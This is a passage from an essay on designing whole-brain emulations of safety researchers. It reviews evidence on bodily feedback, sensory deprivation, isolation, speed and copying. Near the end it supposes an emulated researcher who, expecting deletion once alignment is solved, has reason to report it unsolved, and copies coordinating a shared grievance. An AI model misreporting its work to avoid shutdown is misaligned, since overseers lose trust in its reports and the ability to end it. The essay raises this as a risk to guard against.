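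Pure autonomic failure destroys the nerves behind automatic responses such as a racing pulse or sweating, usually starting in middle age. In *Social and motivational functioning is not critically dependent on feedback*, Heims and colleagues (2004) tested six patients with this illness on the same game. The patients chose from the good decks more often than healthy people did, so the small sample cannot explain why no deficit appeared. They also did normally at recognising facial expressions, working out what other people think, and tests of social understanding. They did worse only at attributing emotions, and Heims and colleagues say that result needs confirmation.

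The evidence on the other side is weaker. Damasio's laboratory found mild difficulty with the game in 20 people with peripheral neuropathy, which damages the nerves that carry signals from the body to the brain, but had published this only in conference abstracts when Dunn and colleagues wrote. Another group studied epilepsy patients with implanted vagus nerve stimulators. The patients started badly and improved when the stimulator was on without their knowledge, but started well and got worse when it was off. Their overall scores did not differ between the two conditions.

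Facial movement also seems unnecessary for emotion. According to *Applying Evolutionary Thinking to the Study of Emotion*, people with facial paralysis from Möbius syndrome feel emotions and recognise expressions normally. Heims and colleagues suggest that decades of habits learned with a working body may have protected their own patients, but Möbius syndrome is present from birth, so people with it never had normal facial feedback to learn from.

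Other conditions take away movement or some sensation. A person with locked-in syndrome is conscious but can move little except the eyes, though many such patients can still feel their bodies. Ian Waterman lost touch and the sense of posture below the neck at 19, and taught himself to walk again by watching his legs. An emulated researcher with a poor body model might have to learn to move in a similar way. However, neither condition deprives the brain of hormones or of signals from the heart.

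Defenders of the somatic marker hypothesis can always point to the sources of feedback that patients kept. People with spinal injuries still have the vagus nerve, the face and hormones, people with autonomic failure still have feedback from their muscles, and everyone may have the as-if loop, in which the brain simulates feedback from the body. Dunn and colleagues complain that this makes the theory almost impossible to disprove. *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* goes further, calling the evidence against an important role for the body in producing emotion "rather overwhelming". That is too strong a conclusion to apply to emulations, because no patient has lost all signals from the body at once, as an emulation without a body would. Engineers could test this case by repeatedly starting an emulation from the same saved state and restoring one signal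 at a time.

The as-if loop might also decay without input from a body. Brain scans of 15 people with pure autonomic failure showed less grey matter in the anterior cingulate and insula, perhaps because those areas had lost their usual input. *Neuroanatomical basis for first- and second-order representations of bodily states* (2001) reports that activity in the cingulate and nearby areas also differs in such patients. An emulation might lose its predictions of bodily reactions this way if it can learn, but not if it is frozen. However, the six patients who played the gambling game so well had the same illness.

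All these tests concern bets, faces and feelings. In none of them could patients profit at a stranger's expense, as participants could in the citalopram experiment, so the patients' values may have changed even though their scores were normal. The scores do suggest that judgment can survive the loss of any one major channel from the body.

### Living in a different body

Healthy people accept a new body surprisingly easily. If an experimenter hides someone's hand and strokes it in time with a rubber one, the person comes to feel that the rubber hand is their own. *Real Virtuality*, a code of conduct for virtual reality research, reviews such illusions. A realistic virtual arm in the right position can produce the same feeling without touch. People can also feel that a whole body seen a few steps ahead is theirs, though the illusion is much weaker. People in these experiments know that the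 body isn't theirs.

A new body may also affect attitudes. *Embodiment in Whole-Brain Emulation and its Implications for Death Anxiety* (Linssen and Lemmens, 2016) cites experiments by Yee and Bailenson in which people inferred from an avatar's appearance how they should behave, then changed their attitudes and behaviour to match. If an emulated researcher's avatar looked like someone else, it might therefore influence her a little every day.

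It is hard to say how much a virtual body would change an emulated researcher's values. *Real Virtuality* supports its warnings partly with older psychology, including the Stanford Prison Experiment and a study in which coffee drinkers paid three times as much when a picture of eyes hung above the collection box. Critics have since shown that the prison experiment's guards were coached, and attempts to repeat the watching-eyes effect have had mixed results. Many replications have also failed to find that adopting a facial expression produces the matching emotion. Virtual-reality experiments are a poor guide to years in an avatar because they are short and the volunteers keep their own hearts, hormones and fatigue throughout. They show that the brain's sense of which body it has is flexible, but they are weak evidence that its values are flexible too.

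Delays between a movement and its result spoil the illusion of being present, as do mismatches between where an object is seen and where it is felt. This favours virtual bodies over robots for fast emulations. At five times human speed, a tenth-of-a-second delay in a robot's radio link would feel like half a second, and the robot's arms would seem sluggish.

### Is a simulated body enough?

Some philosophers think these engineering questions miss the point, because a mind is something a living body does. Maurice Merleau-Ponty, a phenomenologist who studied experience from the inside, argued that people do not first think and then operate their bodies like tools. In his example, a woman with a feather in her hat ducks through a doorway without measuring it, because the feather has become part of her "body schema", her unreflective sense of where she is and what she can do. On this view, a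 person who lost their body would also lose the standpoint from which anything matters to them.

Linssen and Lemmens argue from neuroscience that the mind can't be separated from the body. Maps of the body and its surroundings appear throughout the brain, even in frontal areas involved in planning, and there is no clear boundary between moving and sensing and higher thought. They add that abstract ideas grow out of physical experience, so that people understand prices "going up" because they have seen water rise in a cup. They don't rule out uploading, but they conclude that an upload would still need a body, which could be robotic or simulated.

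Heft (2023), in *Virtual Embodiment*, reaches a similar position from Merleau-Ponty's work. Heft argues that just as someone who has lost a leg may still feel it, a person transferred completely into a virtual world would acquire a "phantom body", which that world would prompt to act. If so, an emulated researcher with no simulated body would still experience herself as having one, and might feel unable to move it.

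A stronger objection, and one harder for a simulation to meet, is that living things have to regulate themselves to stay alive. *Embodiment in multimodal large language models* (2025) treats signals from inside the body as different in kind from sights and sounds because an animal must control the conditions those internal signals track or die. A simulated stomach can send a hunger signal, but the emulation will not starve if she ignores it. Perhaps a mind cannot care about anything unless something is really at stake for it.

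*Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026) accepts that consciousness may depend on the body and its surroundings, and argues that the simulation should then include both, along with the loops that connect them to the brain. Engineers could even let simulated starvation weaken the emulation, though this would be cruel.

The research plans depend only on how the emulation behaves. A brain receives the world as nerve impulses and chemicals. If the emulation is accurate and its simulated body delivers the same impulses and chemicals, the emulation will make the same choices as the original would, whether or not anything is really at stake for it. Someone who holds the strong view can still deny that the emulation is conscious or truly cares, but has no reason to predict different behaviour. This argument requires both conditions, so it doesn't apply to a project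 that copies the brain accurately but simulates the hormones poorly.

### Which signals matter most

Sanity probably depends most on a rich, responsive connection to a world. No single sense seems essential, since people who are blind, deaf or unable to feel their limbs can all stay sane, but they have other senses to rely on. Healthy volunteers who lose most of their senses at once can fare worse. We should also assume that an emulation needs a regular sleep cycle to stay sane, unless the engineers can show otherwise.

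The strongest evidence about values concerns chemistry. Drugs that act on serotonin and dopamine changed what people would do for money or pleasure, even though their bodies and senses were intact. The brain makes its own serotonin and dopamine, but hormones from the rest of the body also reach it, and an underactive thyroid can cause low mood and slow thinking. Hormones therefore deserve more care than the small amount of computation they need would suggest. Moment-to-moment feedback from the heart and gut is a lower priority because people decide well without much of it, though nobody has shown that they would treat others the same way after losing all of it.

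Much of the rest looks dispensable for a researcher at a desk. She needs no real oxygen or food, and Sandberg and Bostrom doubt that she needs to feel simulated inflammation. She could probably do without realistic smells, working facial muscles or the detailed feel of her legs, provided she did not find their absence distressing. Since simulating a body takes so little computation, a project might include all of these anyway, except any signal its engineers do not understand. Holding a hormone at the original person's average level, for example, may be safer than using a bad model of how it rises and falls.

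## What happens to people deprived of sensory input?

An emulated researcher would receive only the sensory input that engineers gave her. If they left out a sense, or if her simulated world crashed while the model of her brain kept running, she could lose more input than any living person has lost. The nearest human evidence comes from experiments in sensory deprivation, the deliberate removal of sensory input or its variety. Psychologists ran many of these in the 1950s and 1960s, after some American prisoners in the Korean War confessed to invented crimes and praised their captors. The psychologists wanted to know whether monotony could change what people believe, so they tested judgment as well as perception.

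### The McGill cubicle

In 1954, Bexton, Heron and Scott published the best-known sensory deprivation experiment, conducted in the psychologist Donald Hebb's laboratory at McGill University in Montreal. They paid 22 male students $20 a day to lie on a bed in a lighted cubicle. Each student wore translucent goggles that let in light but no shapes, and cardboard cuffs that reached past his fingertips. A fan masked other sounds. The students could get up to eat or use the toilet, and the pay was good, but few stayed longer than two or three days.

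The students had plenty of light and noise but almost no variety. They grew restless and found it hard to concentrate. Many began to hallucinate, usually seeing points of light or simple patterns at first, and for some these grew into whole scenes. One student saw a line of squirrels marching across a snowfield with sacks over their shoulders. After the students came out, their vision returned to normal within minutes, but some had headaches, confusion and tiredness for up to a day.

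*Experimental Studies of Sensory Deprivation and Social Isolation* (Myers, Murphy and colleagues, 1966) summarises the McGill group's test results. After isolation, students did consistently worse on seven tests, including arranging blocks, matching symbols to digits and drawing in a mirror. They also did worse, though less clearly, on mental arithmetic, number series and anagrams, which they heard and solved while still isolated, after 24 and 48 hours. Some of the loss on the first seven tests may have come from poor coordination, which the later army experiments found for a few hours after release.

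Bexton also tested whether isolation affects belief. *Conceptual and Environmental Complexity as Factors in Attitude Change* (Suedfeld, 1963) describes how 14 isolated students and 17 others listened to recordings that argued for poltergeists and other psychic phenomena. Nine of the isolated students asked to hear more, but only two of the others did, even though Bexton paid the others extra for each repeat. Both groups moved towards belief, the isolated students considerably further. Bexton remarked that most of the students knew little about the evidence on either side, so they had little to weigh against the recordings.

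### Four days in the dark

Myers and colleagues ran a much larger programme with funding from the US Army. Between 1959 and 1961 they approached 551 newly trained soldiers with intelligence scores in about the top 40 percent of the army, and 401 volunteered. The experimenters randomly chose 176 to spend four days alone in dark, nearly soundproof seven-by-nine-foot cubicles, and another 176 to live normally on the base as controls. Each cubicle had a bed, a toilet, water and liquid food. A man could leave whenever he asked, and the only interruptions were four short tests over a loudspeaker.

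Sixty-five of the isolated men (37 percent) left early, most complaining of boredom and restlessness. On a stress scale where 27 meant "steady" and 57 meant "timid", the isolated men averaged about 51 and the controls about 24. Some feared something terrible would happen to them. Others felt the room closing in or thought someone was hiding in it. The distress faded quickly after release, and only one or two men still felt tense the next day.

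The effects on thinking were mixed. After about 76 hours, the men took five short spoken tests that they had also taken before isolation. Compared with the controls, they did worse at listing words that began with a given letter and at counting down from 100 by sevens. They did better at remembering strings of digits, and about equally well at simple arithmetic and a reasoning test about making change. The isolated men who complained most about poor concentration tended to score higher on the two tests where isolation hurt performance, perhaps because they tried harder.

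Isolation even helped with one dull task. The men had to let go of a lever whenever they heard one of 12 tones, which came at irregular intervals over 48 minutes. The isolated men responded slowly to an average of 3.1 tones, compared with 4.8 for controls in lighted rooms and 6.7 for controls in dark ones.

An emulated researcher who lost sensory input for a few days might therefore still pass a brief check of her abilities. Myers and colleagues warn that their short tests could have missed serious problems, since sleep-deprived people can also rally for one. None of the soldiers had to follow a long argument or decide whether a line of work was worth continuing.

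### Who changed their minds?

The table shows four experiments on influence, the first three from the army programme and the last by Suedfeld. The points in the last two rows come from ratings of nations as good or bad, pleasant or unpleasant, and clean or dirty, which add up to a score between 3 and 21 for each nation.

| What people heard | Isolated / not isolated | Time alone before the test | Result |
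|---|---|---|---|
| Other people's wrong answers when matching series of tones | 39 / 40 | 72 hours | no significant overall difference |
| A one-sided message against their own view of Turks | 45 / 64 | 48 hours | isolated men asked for it more often but changed their views no more |
| Names of nations paired with pleasant or unpleasant words | 62 / 62 | 48 hours | among men who missed the purpose, ratings of two nations ended 2.7 points apart in the intended direction, against 0.5 for controls |
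| A case for Turks, then a slightly weaker case against them | 30 / 30 | 22–24 hours | isolated students became 2.5 points more favourable, controls 0.3 |

The first experiment created group pressure with recorded voices, which each man took for other soldiers. The voices agreed on a wrong answer to six of 18 problems, and the men went along about 30 percent of the time, whether or not they had been isolated. Isolation seemed to matter only among the 49 men who had made mistakes in a practice round. Among them, 82 percent of the less intelligent isolated men conformed more than the median, compared with 36 percent of the more intelligent isolated men and about 45 percent of the controls.

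Isolation may even have made some men more stubborn. After hearing the one-sided message about Turks, the more intelligent isolated men shifted by about 1.8 points on average, compared with 4.3 to 4.9 for the other groups. This difference may be due to chance, but it fits the word-pairing experiment, in which isolated men resisted the procedure if they saw through it but not if they took it for a memory exercise. Suedfeld also presented his experiment as a memory test. In the two experiments where isolation clearly increased influence, isolated people differed from controls by about 0.6 and 0.7 standard deviations, a moderate effect.

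Suedfeld also asked whether the way people think protects them. He chose 60 students who felt neutral about Turks from a pool of 334 volunteers. He used a sentence-completion test to sort them into three groups by how readily they combined conflicting information. He called the simplest thinkers "concrete" and the most complex "abstract", though his abstract group was only moderately abstract. Half of each group lay in a dark, silent room for a day. The others spent the day mostly in a university library and the night in a quiet basement. Everyone then heard the same two-part message in the dark. A listener who weighed both parts should have stayed close to neutral.

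The isolated concrete thinkers became 4.2 points more favourable to Turks, the middle group 2.3 and the abstract group 1.0, which was too small to distinguish from no change. Concrete thinkers who were not isolated also became 1.3 points more favourable, while abstract thinkers who were not isolated became 0.7 points less favourable. Subtracting the controls' changes leaves an effect of isolation of 2.9 points for the concrete group, 1.9 for the middle group and 1.7 for the abstract group. With only ten people in each condition, these effects did not differ significantly. The experiment therefore does not show that isolation affects abstract thinkers less, which would have been good news for a project that copies careful researchers.

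The isolated students recalled an average of 42.5 of the passage's 72 ideas and the controls recalled 42.2, so the isolated students did not simply pay closer attention. They did rate the passage more highly, which suggests that people who have heard nothing for a day are grateful for almost any information and less critical of it.

There is no good evidence that the changes lasted. In the word-pairing experiment, the isolated men no longer differed from the controls when retested after their release. Suedfeld measured the students' attitudes immediately after the message and did not follow up with them later.

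Few of these people cared much about Turks or Armenians, and Suedfeld doubted that a day in the dark could change strong attitudes about things that matter to a person. He does describe one experiment on a more personal attitude, in which psychiatric patients spent four hours in darkness and silence and then heard a 14-minute tape telling them that they were more likeable than they thought. Their opinions of themselves rose more than those of patients who heard the tape without isolation. But this message was welcome, and the patients' opinions of themselves may already have been fragile.

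Sensory deprivation would probably threaten an emulated researcher's judgment mainly on questions where she has no settled view. After a day without input, she would probably still care whether humanity went extinct, but she might be too ready to accept the first account she heard of an unfamiliar safety method. Assessing such methods would be much of her job.

### How much was expectation?

In 1964 the psychologists Martin Orne and Karl Scheibe put volunteers alone in an ordinary lighted room for a few hours. They asked some volunteers for a medical history and a signed release form, and showed them a "panic button" they could press to get out. They told the rest they were a control group. Volunteers with the button reported many more perceptual distortions, more trouble thinking and more anxiety, although the room did not deprive them of sensory input. Many of the famous effects of sensory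 deprivation might therefore have come from frightening preparations and the volunteers' wish to be good subjects.

The army programme's results partly supported this criticism. In a pilot study, men spent ten minutes in the dark after hearing either that visions were normal there or that only psychiatric patients had them. Those told that visions were normal reported more. A later experiment showed that visions did not require long isolation. Men who had been alone for two or three days reported visions that were no more frequent or elaborate than those of controls who had just entered a dark room. About three-quarters of each group saw something within half an hour.

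To test the role of expectation, Myers and colleagues asked 120 other soldiers to spend half an hour in a cubicle and predict how four days there would feel. The soldiers came close on general mood, but they correctly predicted only five of 23 specific reactions, such as loneliness or vivid dreams, and got eight completely wrong. Expectation may have made the overall accounts of the men who stayed four days gloomier, but it does not easily explain the specific reactions they reported.

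More recent experiments at University College London left out the panic button. *Psychotic-Like Experiences and Their Cognitive Appraisal Under Short-Term Sensory Deprivation* (Daniel, Lovatt and Mason, 2014) compared 18 people who were prone to hallucinations with 18 who were not. Each person spent 25 minutes in a dark, silent chamber and 25 minutes alone in an office. In the less prone group, scores for perceptual distortions averaged 1.2 in ordinary life, 2.1 in the office and 4.9 in the chamber. The more prone group averaged 3.3, 5.8 and 10.8. Anxiety, paranoia and delusional thinking did not rise significantly.

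Fifteen people had experiences clear enough to discuss in an interview. They heard music or buzzing insects, saw faces and animals, or felt that they had left their bodies. They nearly always attributed these experiences to their own minds. A hallucination does little harm to judgment if the person knows what it is. But after several days, some of the soldiers no longer knew they were hallucinating and were convinced that the experimenters had projected pictures on the walls.

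Daniel and Mason (2015), in *Predicting Psychotic-Like Experiences during Sensory Deprivation*, repeated the 25-minute session with 46 people. Odd experiences increased more in people who were anxious at the time or prone to hallucinations. Neither suggestibility nor a tendency to fantasise predicted the increase, so the reports were probably not just compliance. Expectation may still have contributed, since the experimenters had warned everyone that they might have unusual sensations. In the 2014 study, people who began in the office reported more odd experiences in both rooms, perhaps because they thought the experimenters wanted them to.

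The visions therefore seem to be a real effect of deprivation, but much of the fear depends on how people understand their situation. Expectation is a weaker explanation for the changes of opinion, because Suedfeld told both the isolated students and the controls that they were in a study of learning.

Flotation gives further evidence that the setting matters. Floaters lie in salt water in a dark, soundproof tank, usually for between half an hour and several hours. *Sensory Deprivation and the Brain*, a review by Marazziti, Russomanno and colleagues (2026), links flotation to less anxiety, lower cortisol (a stress hormone) and greater well-being. A float tank removes more sights and sounds than the McGill goggles and fan did, but floaters choose a short session that they expect to enjoy. The soldiers had volunteered too, so choice alone is not enough to make deprivation pleasant, and its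 length probably also matters.

### A brain that supplies its own input

Marazziti and colleagues describe a theory that healthy people hallucinate during sensory deprivation because areas of cortex become overexcitable when their usual input stops, and then begin to produce perceptions by themselves. Similarly, people with Charles Bonnet syndrome, who have lost much of their sight but have no psychiatric illness, see complex figures or scenes. Some people with hearing loss hear music that isn't playing.

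Daniel and colleagues discuss another explanation, in which the brain constantly predicts what signals the senses will send and uses the actual signals to correct its predictions. In darkness and silence the signals are weak and noisy, so a wrong prediction can go uncorrected and the person experiences it as a sight or sound. The two explanations are compatible, because overexcited cells could produce the noise in which the brain finds a pattern. But Marazziti and colleagues say that few studies have directly examined the human brain during prolonged total deprivation, and they know of none that used brain scans to measure dopamine activity.

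On either account, hallucinations come from the normal working of the brain, so an accurate emulation should have them too. A project could use this to test an emulation's fidelity. If a person spent 25 minutes in a dark chamber before her scan and saw only faint lights, her emulation should see much the same in a simulated chamber. If it heard vivid voices instead, that would suggest an error in the copy.

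Longer deprivation can also change the brain. Marazziti and colleagues cite a study in which sighted people wore blindfolds for five days and their visual areas began to respond to touch and sound. In mice, blocking the nostrils for a day altered the enzymes that make dopamine in the part of the cortex that handles smell. An emulation that can learn might therefore remain different after its input returned. A frozen emulation would not change in this way, but it could still hallucinate while it lacked input.

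### From volunteers to emulations

The volunteers lost much less than an emulation could. The table compares the isolated soldiers with two possible emulations.

| | Soldiers in the dark | Emulation without input | Emulation in a rich simulated world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sight and hearing | darkness and near silence, with a few spoken tests | no signals | varied scenes, speech and other sounds |
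| The body | touch, posture, heartbeat and hunger | no signals | simulated |
| Food and sleep | both whenever they wanted | no food, and sleep only if the brain model produces it | meals and a daily cycle |
| Length | four days, known in advance | until someone notices | not applicable |
| A way out | on request | none, unless engineers build one | pause or change of scene |

Healthy eyes keep sending irregular signals to the brain even in the dark. An emulation with nothing connected to its optic nerves would lose those signals too. No volunteer or patient has lost every signal at once, so the volunteers' experience is more likely to understate the danger than to overstate it. The army sample was also unusually robust, because psychiatrists had screened the men, the most reluctant had not volunteered, and those who suffered most could leave before the later tests.

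An emulated researcher without sensory input would probably hallucinate and lose track of time, and might come to trust the first voice she heard. She might also slip into something like sleep or hardly think at all. Engineers should not ask for her opinion while she is deprived of input or soon afterwards.

The simplest protection is to stop the brain model automatically whenever its input stops, so that the emulated researcher experiences no gap. No experimenter could do this for a soldier. It matters more when she runs at high speed. At five times human speed, a five-minute fault would give her the same 25 minutes of darkness as the London volunteers, and a 19-hour fault would give her about four days. The project could also reset her to a state saved before the fault.

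An emulated researcher in a rich simulated world might not be deprived at all. Nothing in these experiments suggests that a person would hallucinate or become easier to persuade because the sights and sounds came from a computer. But the soldiers had also lost all company, and the experiments cannot separate the effects of loneliness from those of darkness. She might therefore still suffer some of these effects in a simulated world with nobody else in it.

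### How much input would be enough?

None of these experimenters gradually increased the input to find the point at which the effects disappeared, so the evidence does not give a minimum, but it does show what was enough for the controls. Suedfeld's students had a library, a walk, permission to see a film and a quiet night, and their attitudes did not change significantly. The army controls had light duties, a shop, a library and a cinema. Engineers should aim for at least that much variety and treat anything closer to an empty room as untested. In the London study, even 25 minutes alone in an office slightly raised perceptual distortions, though the participants' expectations may explain that.

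The variety and meaning of sensory input matter more than its intensity. Constant light and noise did not protect the McGill students. When the soldiers could pull a lever to hear a plain tone or a steady hiss, the isolated men showed no reliable sign of wanting it more than the controls did. When a hiss was already playing and the lever turned it off, 70 percent of the isolated men were still pulling after 20 minutes, compared with 23 percent of the controls. But isolated men asked to hear the message about Turks more often than controls did, even though it contradicted their opinions. Filling an emulation's senses with meaningless signals could therefore make things worse.

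Evidence also supports some simple additions. The emulated researcher should work in a lighted room, because soldiers reasoned better in the light even before isolation. She should have a clock and a regular day. After four hours in the dark, the men who later quit overestimated the time by an average of 3.7 hours, compared with 1.1 hours for those who stayed. She should be able to pause the simulation herself, but engineers should present this as an ordinary control, since Orne and Scheibe's work suggests that an emergency button can itself cause alarm.

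An emulated researcher would also need more than one source of information. Suedfeld compared the experimenter's position with that of an interrogator who is a prisoner's only human contact. An operator who supplied everything she read and heard would have similar power over her, even if her simulated surroundings were rich in sensory detail. She should be free to choose what she reads and to hear from people who disagree with the operator, especially before she judges the operator's work.

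## What would years of isolated, fast or powerful work do to them?

An emulated researcher would live in conditions no human has experienced, even with an accurate brain model, a good simulated body and a varied world around her. She might work for years with a handful of colleagues or with none. She might think many times faster than her friends, know that other copies of her exist, and give advice that determines what happens to dangerous AI systems. People have faced some of these conditions separately, in polar stations, mock spacecraft, prison cells and positions of power. The evidence is fairly good for small isolated crews and almost absent for speed and copying.

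### Small crews on long missions

In the Mars-500 experiment, six men spent 520 days sealed in chambers in Moscow to simulate a flight to Mars and back. Basner, Dinges and colleagues measured their mood, stress, conflicts and alertness every week (*Psychological and Behavioral Changes during Confinement in a 520-Day Simulated Interplanetary Mission*, 2014). All six finished, and on average they reported little depression or stress.

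The averages hide large differences between the men. One reported some symptoms of depression in 93 percent of the weeks, though usually too slight to count as even mild depression. Another slept worse as the mission went on and began to fail tests of alertness. A third drifted onto a 25-hour day, and a fourth split his sleep between the night and daytime naps. Only two showed no disturbance. Most of these differences appeared early and lasted, so a trial of a few months might reveal which researchers would cope. But the man with the depressive symptoms had also scored lowest, before the mission, on a test of how much people flatter themselves in questionnaires, so some of the others may have felt worse than they admitted.

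The crew reported 41 conflicts with mission control and eight with one another. If emulated researchers behaved the same way, they would get on well together but quarrel with their supervisors.

Sandal, van de Vijver and Smith (2018), in *Psychological Hibernation in Antarctica*, followed two crews, 27 people in all, who each spent about ten months at Concordia, a French-Italian station 1,000 kilometres inland in Antarctica. Every month the crews answered questions about their mood and how they dealt with problems. In midwinter they relied less on every coping strategy the researchers measured, including tackling problems directly, avoiding them, and telling themselves that things could be worse. Positive feelings also dipped, but negative feelings stayed low throughout. The researchers suggest that people in these conditions enter a kind of psychological hibernation.

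An emulated researcher in that state might say she felt fine but get little done. However, midwinter at Concordia also brings darkness and extreme cold, and the air is thin all year. Engineers could leave all of these conditions out of a simulation. In *Psychological factors in exceptional, extreme and torturous environments*, Leach (2016) notes that winter crews often become irritable, low and forgetful, but few become clinically ill and some feel they have benefited.

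### Did the crews' values change?

The psychologist Gro Sandal and several colleagues have surveyed crews during missions about their values. Their questionnaire describes 21 people, and crew members rate how similar they are to each one on a six-point scale. The answers are used to score ten values, including benevolence (care for the people one deals with every day), universalism (concern for all people and for nature), power (status and control over others) and self-direction (independence of thought and action).

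Sandal and Smith gave the questionnaire to 12 men before, during and after their stays on the International Space Station (*Value dynamics and interpersonal tension among astronauts during International Space Station missions*, 2026). Sandal and Bye used it in Mars-500 (*Value diversity and crew relationships during a simulated space flight to Mars*, 2015). Sandal, Smith and colleagues added a 105-day simulation (*Personal values and crew dynamics during long duration space missions*, 2019), and Ma, Sandal and colleagues studied a Chinese crew (*Personal value diversity in confinement and isolation*, 2019).

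| Crew | Days | Values that fell | Values that rose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 men on the space station | 168–215 | benevolence and security, which later recovered | power and pleasure, which later declined |
| 6 men in Mars-500 | 520 | benevolence, tradition, novelty | self-direction |
| 6 men in the 105-day simulation | 105 | benevolence | self-direction |
| 4 people in a Chinese simulation | 180 | power, universalism | benevolence |

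On the space station, benevolence fell by roughly a third of a point by the middle of the mission, according to the fitted curve. That is a little over half a standard deviation, about as much as an ordinary adult's values might shift in several years. A week or so after landing, the men ranked their values almost as they had before launch, except that power had moved up from last place. Universalism stayed at the top and did not change significantly. This is mildly reassuring, because the research plans depend more on a copy's concern for humanity (universalism) than on its warmth towards colleagues (benevolence).

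These are very small studies, and the space station study had no comparison group on Earth. Seven of its 20 tests for change over time were significant, where chance alone would produce about one. But isolation may not be the cause, because three crew members left the station and three others arrived around the middle of each man's stay. The Chinese crew changed in nearly the opposite direction. Months in a small group can evidently shift what people say they value, but the direction seems to depend on the group.

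A small crew could also lose its judgment by agreeing too readily. Sandal, Bye and van de Vijver (2011), in *Personal values and crew compatibility*, looked for this "groupthink" in the 105-day simulation and found none. The men did not come to see one another as more alike, and they split into three subgroups with different values. But they were six different people from three countries, whereas six copies of one researcher would agree about most things from the start.

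### A year alone

Prisons isolate people for longer than any experimenter could. In Colorado, men in "administrative segregation" spent about 23 hours a day in a single cell, for two years on average. O'Keefe, Klebe and colleagues expected these men's mental health to decline. Their *One Year Longitudinal Study of the Psychological Effects of Administrative Segregation* compared the segregated men with men in ordinary prisons and in a psychiatric prison. All 247 men took written tests about every three months for a year. According to the National Institute of Justice's *Study Raises Questions About Psychological Effects of Solitary Confinement* (2012), all the groups improved at first and then stayed fairly stable. Overall, 20 percent of the men improved and 7 percent got worse.

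The psychiatrist Stuart Grassian attacked the study in *"Fatal Flaws" in the Colorado Solitary Confinement Study* (2010). He argued that prisoners hide their distress because showing weakness is dangerous, so their answers were worthless. He also cited prison records of 37 psychiatric emergencies among the 59 mentally ill men in segregation and three among the 33 in ordinary prisons.

In the National Institute of Justice's *Reflections on Colorado's Administrative Segregation Study* (2017), one of the researchers replied that the team had counted emergencies too generously, and that one man with a long history of self-harm accounted for many of them. The prisoners had also reported a lot of distress, more than people outside prison do. The number of men who had emergencies is a fairer measure than the number of emergencies. Ten men had them in segregation and two in ordinary prisons, a difference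 that chance could easily produce in groups this small.

The study has other weaknesses that are harder to dismiss. The men had already spent an average of 30 days in segregation when they took the first test, so the study would have missed any decline before then. Conditions in Colorado may also have been milder than elsewhere, since well-behaved prisoners could earn televisions and more family visits. The psychologist Craig Haney concludes in *The Psychological Effects of Solitary Confinement* (2018) that the results should be disregarded. Human Rights Watch (2011), which had a representative on the study's advisory committee, defended the researchers' good faith.

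Other studies point towards harm. *Shedding Light on “the Hole”* (Luigi, Dellazizzo and colleagues, 2020) combined five studies covering 4,517 prisoners, including the first three months of the Colorado data. Prisoners who had been in solitary confinement scored about 0.45 standard deviations higher on psychological symptoms. Prisons tend to isolate people who are already troubled, which probably explains some of the difference, but several studies found more self-harm even after adjusting for earlier mental illness. Setting an end date for the isolation may not help much, since *Association between mental illness and disciplinary confinement*, a review of isolation used as punishment for a set period, found similar harm.

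None of this research measured prisoners' values, and it offers only hints about their judgment. Leach cites a court's 1910 observation that prisoners in solitary confinement confess more easily, whether or not the confession is true. He thinks much of the damage comes from a loss of meaning, and points out that hermits, who choose to be alone, may thrive. An emulated researcher would be better off than a prisoner in that she would have work she believed in and could be allowed visitors. Unlike a hermit, though, she could not return to her old life.

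### When everyone else slows down

An emulated researcher would not feel sped up if her simulated world ran at the same rate as her brain. A cup of tea would seem to cool as slowly as it always had. She would notice the difference only when she dealt with someone outside the simulation. The table shows how long some outside events would seem to take at three speeds. The slowest of these is about as fast as early emulations could run.

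| Outside event | 5 times human speed | 100 times | 10,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| One spoken word | 2 seconds | 40 seconds | over an hour |
| A reply that takes an hour | 5 hours | 4 days | 14 months |
| A colleague's night's sleep | 40 hours | 33 days | 9 years |
| A year of the original's life | 5 years | 100 years | 10,000 years |

An emulated researcher running at five times human speed could still hold a phone call if software compressed the other person's pauses, but she would probably prefer email. At a hundred times, a friend who took a day to reply would keep her waiting 100 days. At 10,000 times, she would live and work for longer than recorded history while her original grew one year older. Wyeth, in *Alignment as uploading with more steps*, thought an emulation might go insane at this speed, though he expects any competent plan to avoid it. He was imagining a copy that ran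 faster than everything else, whereas one with companions at its own speed would not be alone.

The nearest human evidence comes from delayed radio links. In the last 35 days of the 105-day simulation, messages took 20 minutes to travel each way, and the crew blamed more of their tension on differences in values. But they also received no new supplies and had to plan more of their own work, so the delay may not have been the cause. An emulation running at a hundred times human speed would experience the same 40-minute round-trip wait if the person outside took 24 seconds to answer.

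Delay could affect judgment even if it caused no distress. A researcher who has to wait four days for each answer will stop asking small questions, which are often how people discover they have misunderstood something. By the time a colleague objected to one of her assumptions, she might have built a month of work on it.

### Whose side would a copy be on?

Wyeth says he cares about equally for future versions of himself, whether biological or digital, and expects this to remain almost as true after he and his copy separate. This is partly because, before the scan, he does not know which of the two he will become. But once the copy wakes up, it knows which one it is and can no longer look forward to the original's good fortune.

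No human has been in this position. Identical twins are often devoted to each other, but they don't have the same memories or a claim to the same marriage. The copy would compete with the original for the same home and spouse. Even a normal person in that situation would probably also form interests the original never had, such as not being switched off when the project ends.

This matters less for research than it might seem. Wyeth suggests that committed altruists, whose values hardly refer to themselves, may be roughly aligned with one another even though they are not copies. A copy of such a person could resent her original and still work honestly to prevent a catastrophe, because that goal is not about either of them. The danger is greater when the project's interests conflict with the copy's own. For example, a researcher who expects to be deleted once the safety problem is solved has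 a reason to conclude that it is still unsolved.

Copying a researcher many times could make such a conflict more serious. One disaffected employee can resign or complain, but a thousand copies of her would have the same grievance at the same time and could easily guess one another's plans.

### What power does to judgment

*Should We Let Uploaded Brains Take Over the World?*, a Scientific American opinion piece about economist Robin Hanson's book *The Age of Em*, points out that speed and copying together could turn one uploaded brain into a vast population of very fast thinkers. Even without such a population, people might come to rely on an emulated researcher's advice because they could no longer check it.

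Psychologists have claimed for decades that power makes people worse at seeing other points of view. In a 2006 experiment, Adam Galinsky and colleagues asked some people to remember having power over someone and others to remember being in someone's power, then had them all draw a letter E on their own foreheads. Those who remembered having power were almost three times as likely to draw it so that it looked right to themselves and backwards to everyone else. But in 2016 a large replication project, Many Labs 3, repeated another experiment from the same paper and found no effect. A study of 42 people reported that standing in a "power pose" changed their hormones and made them take more risks, but a later study of 200 found neither effect.

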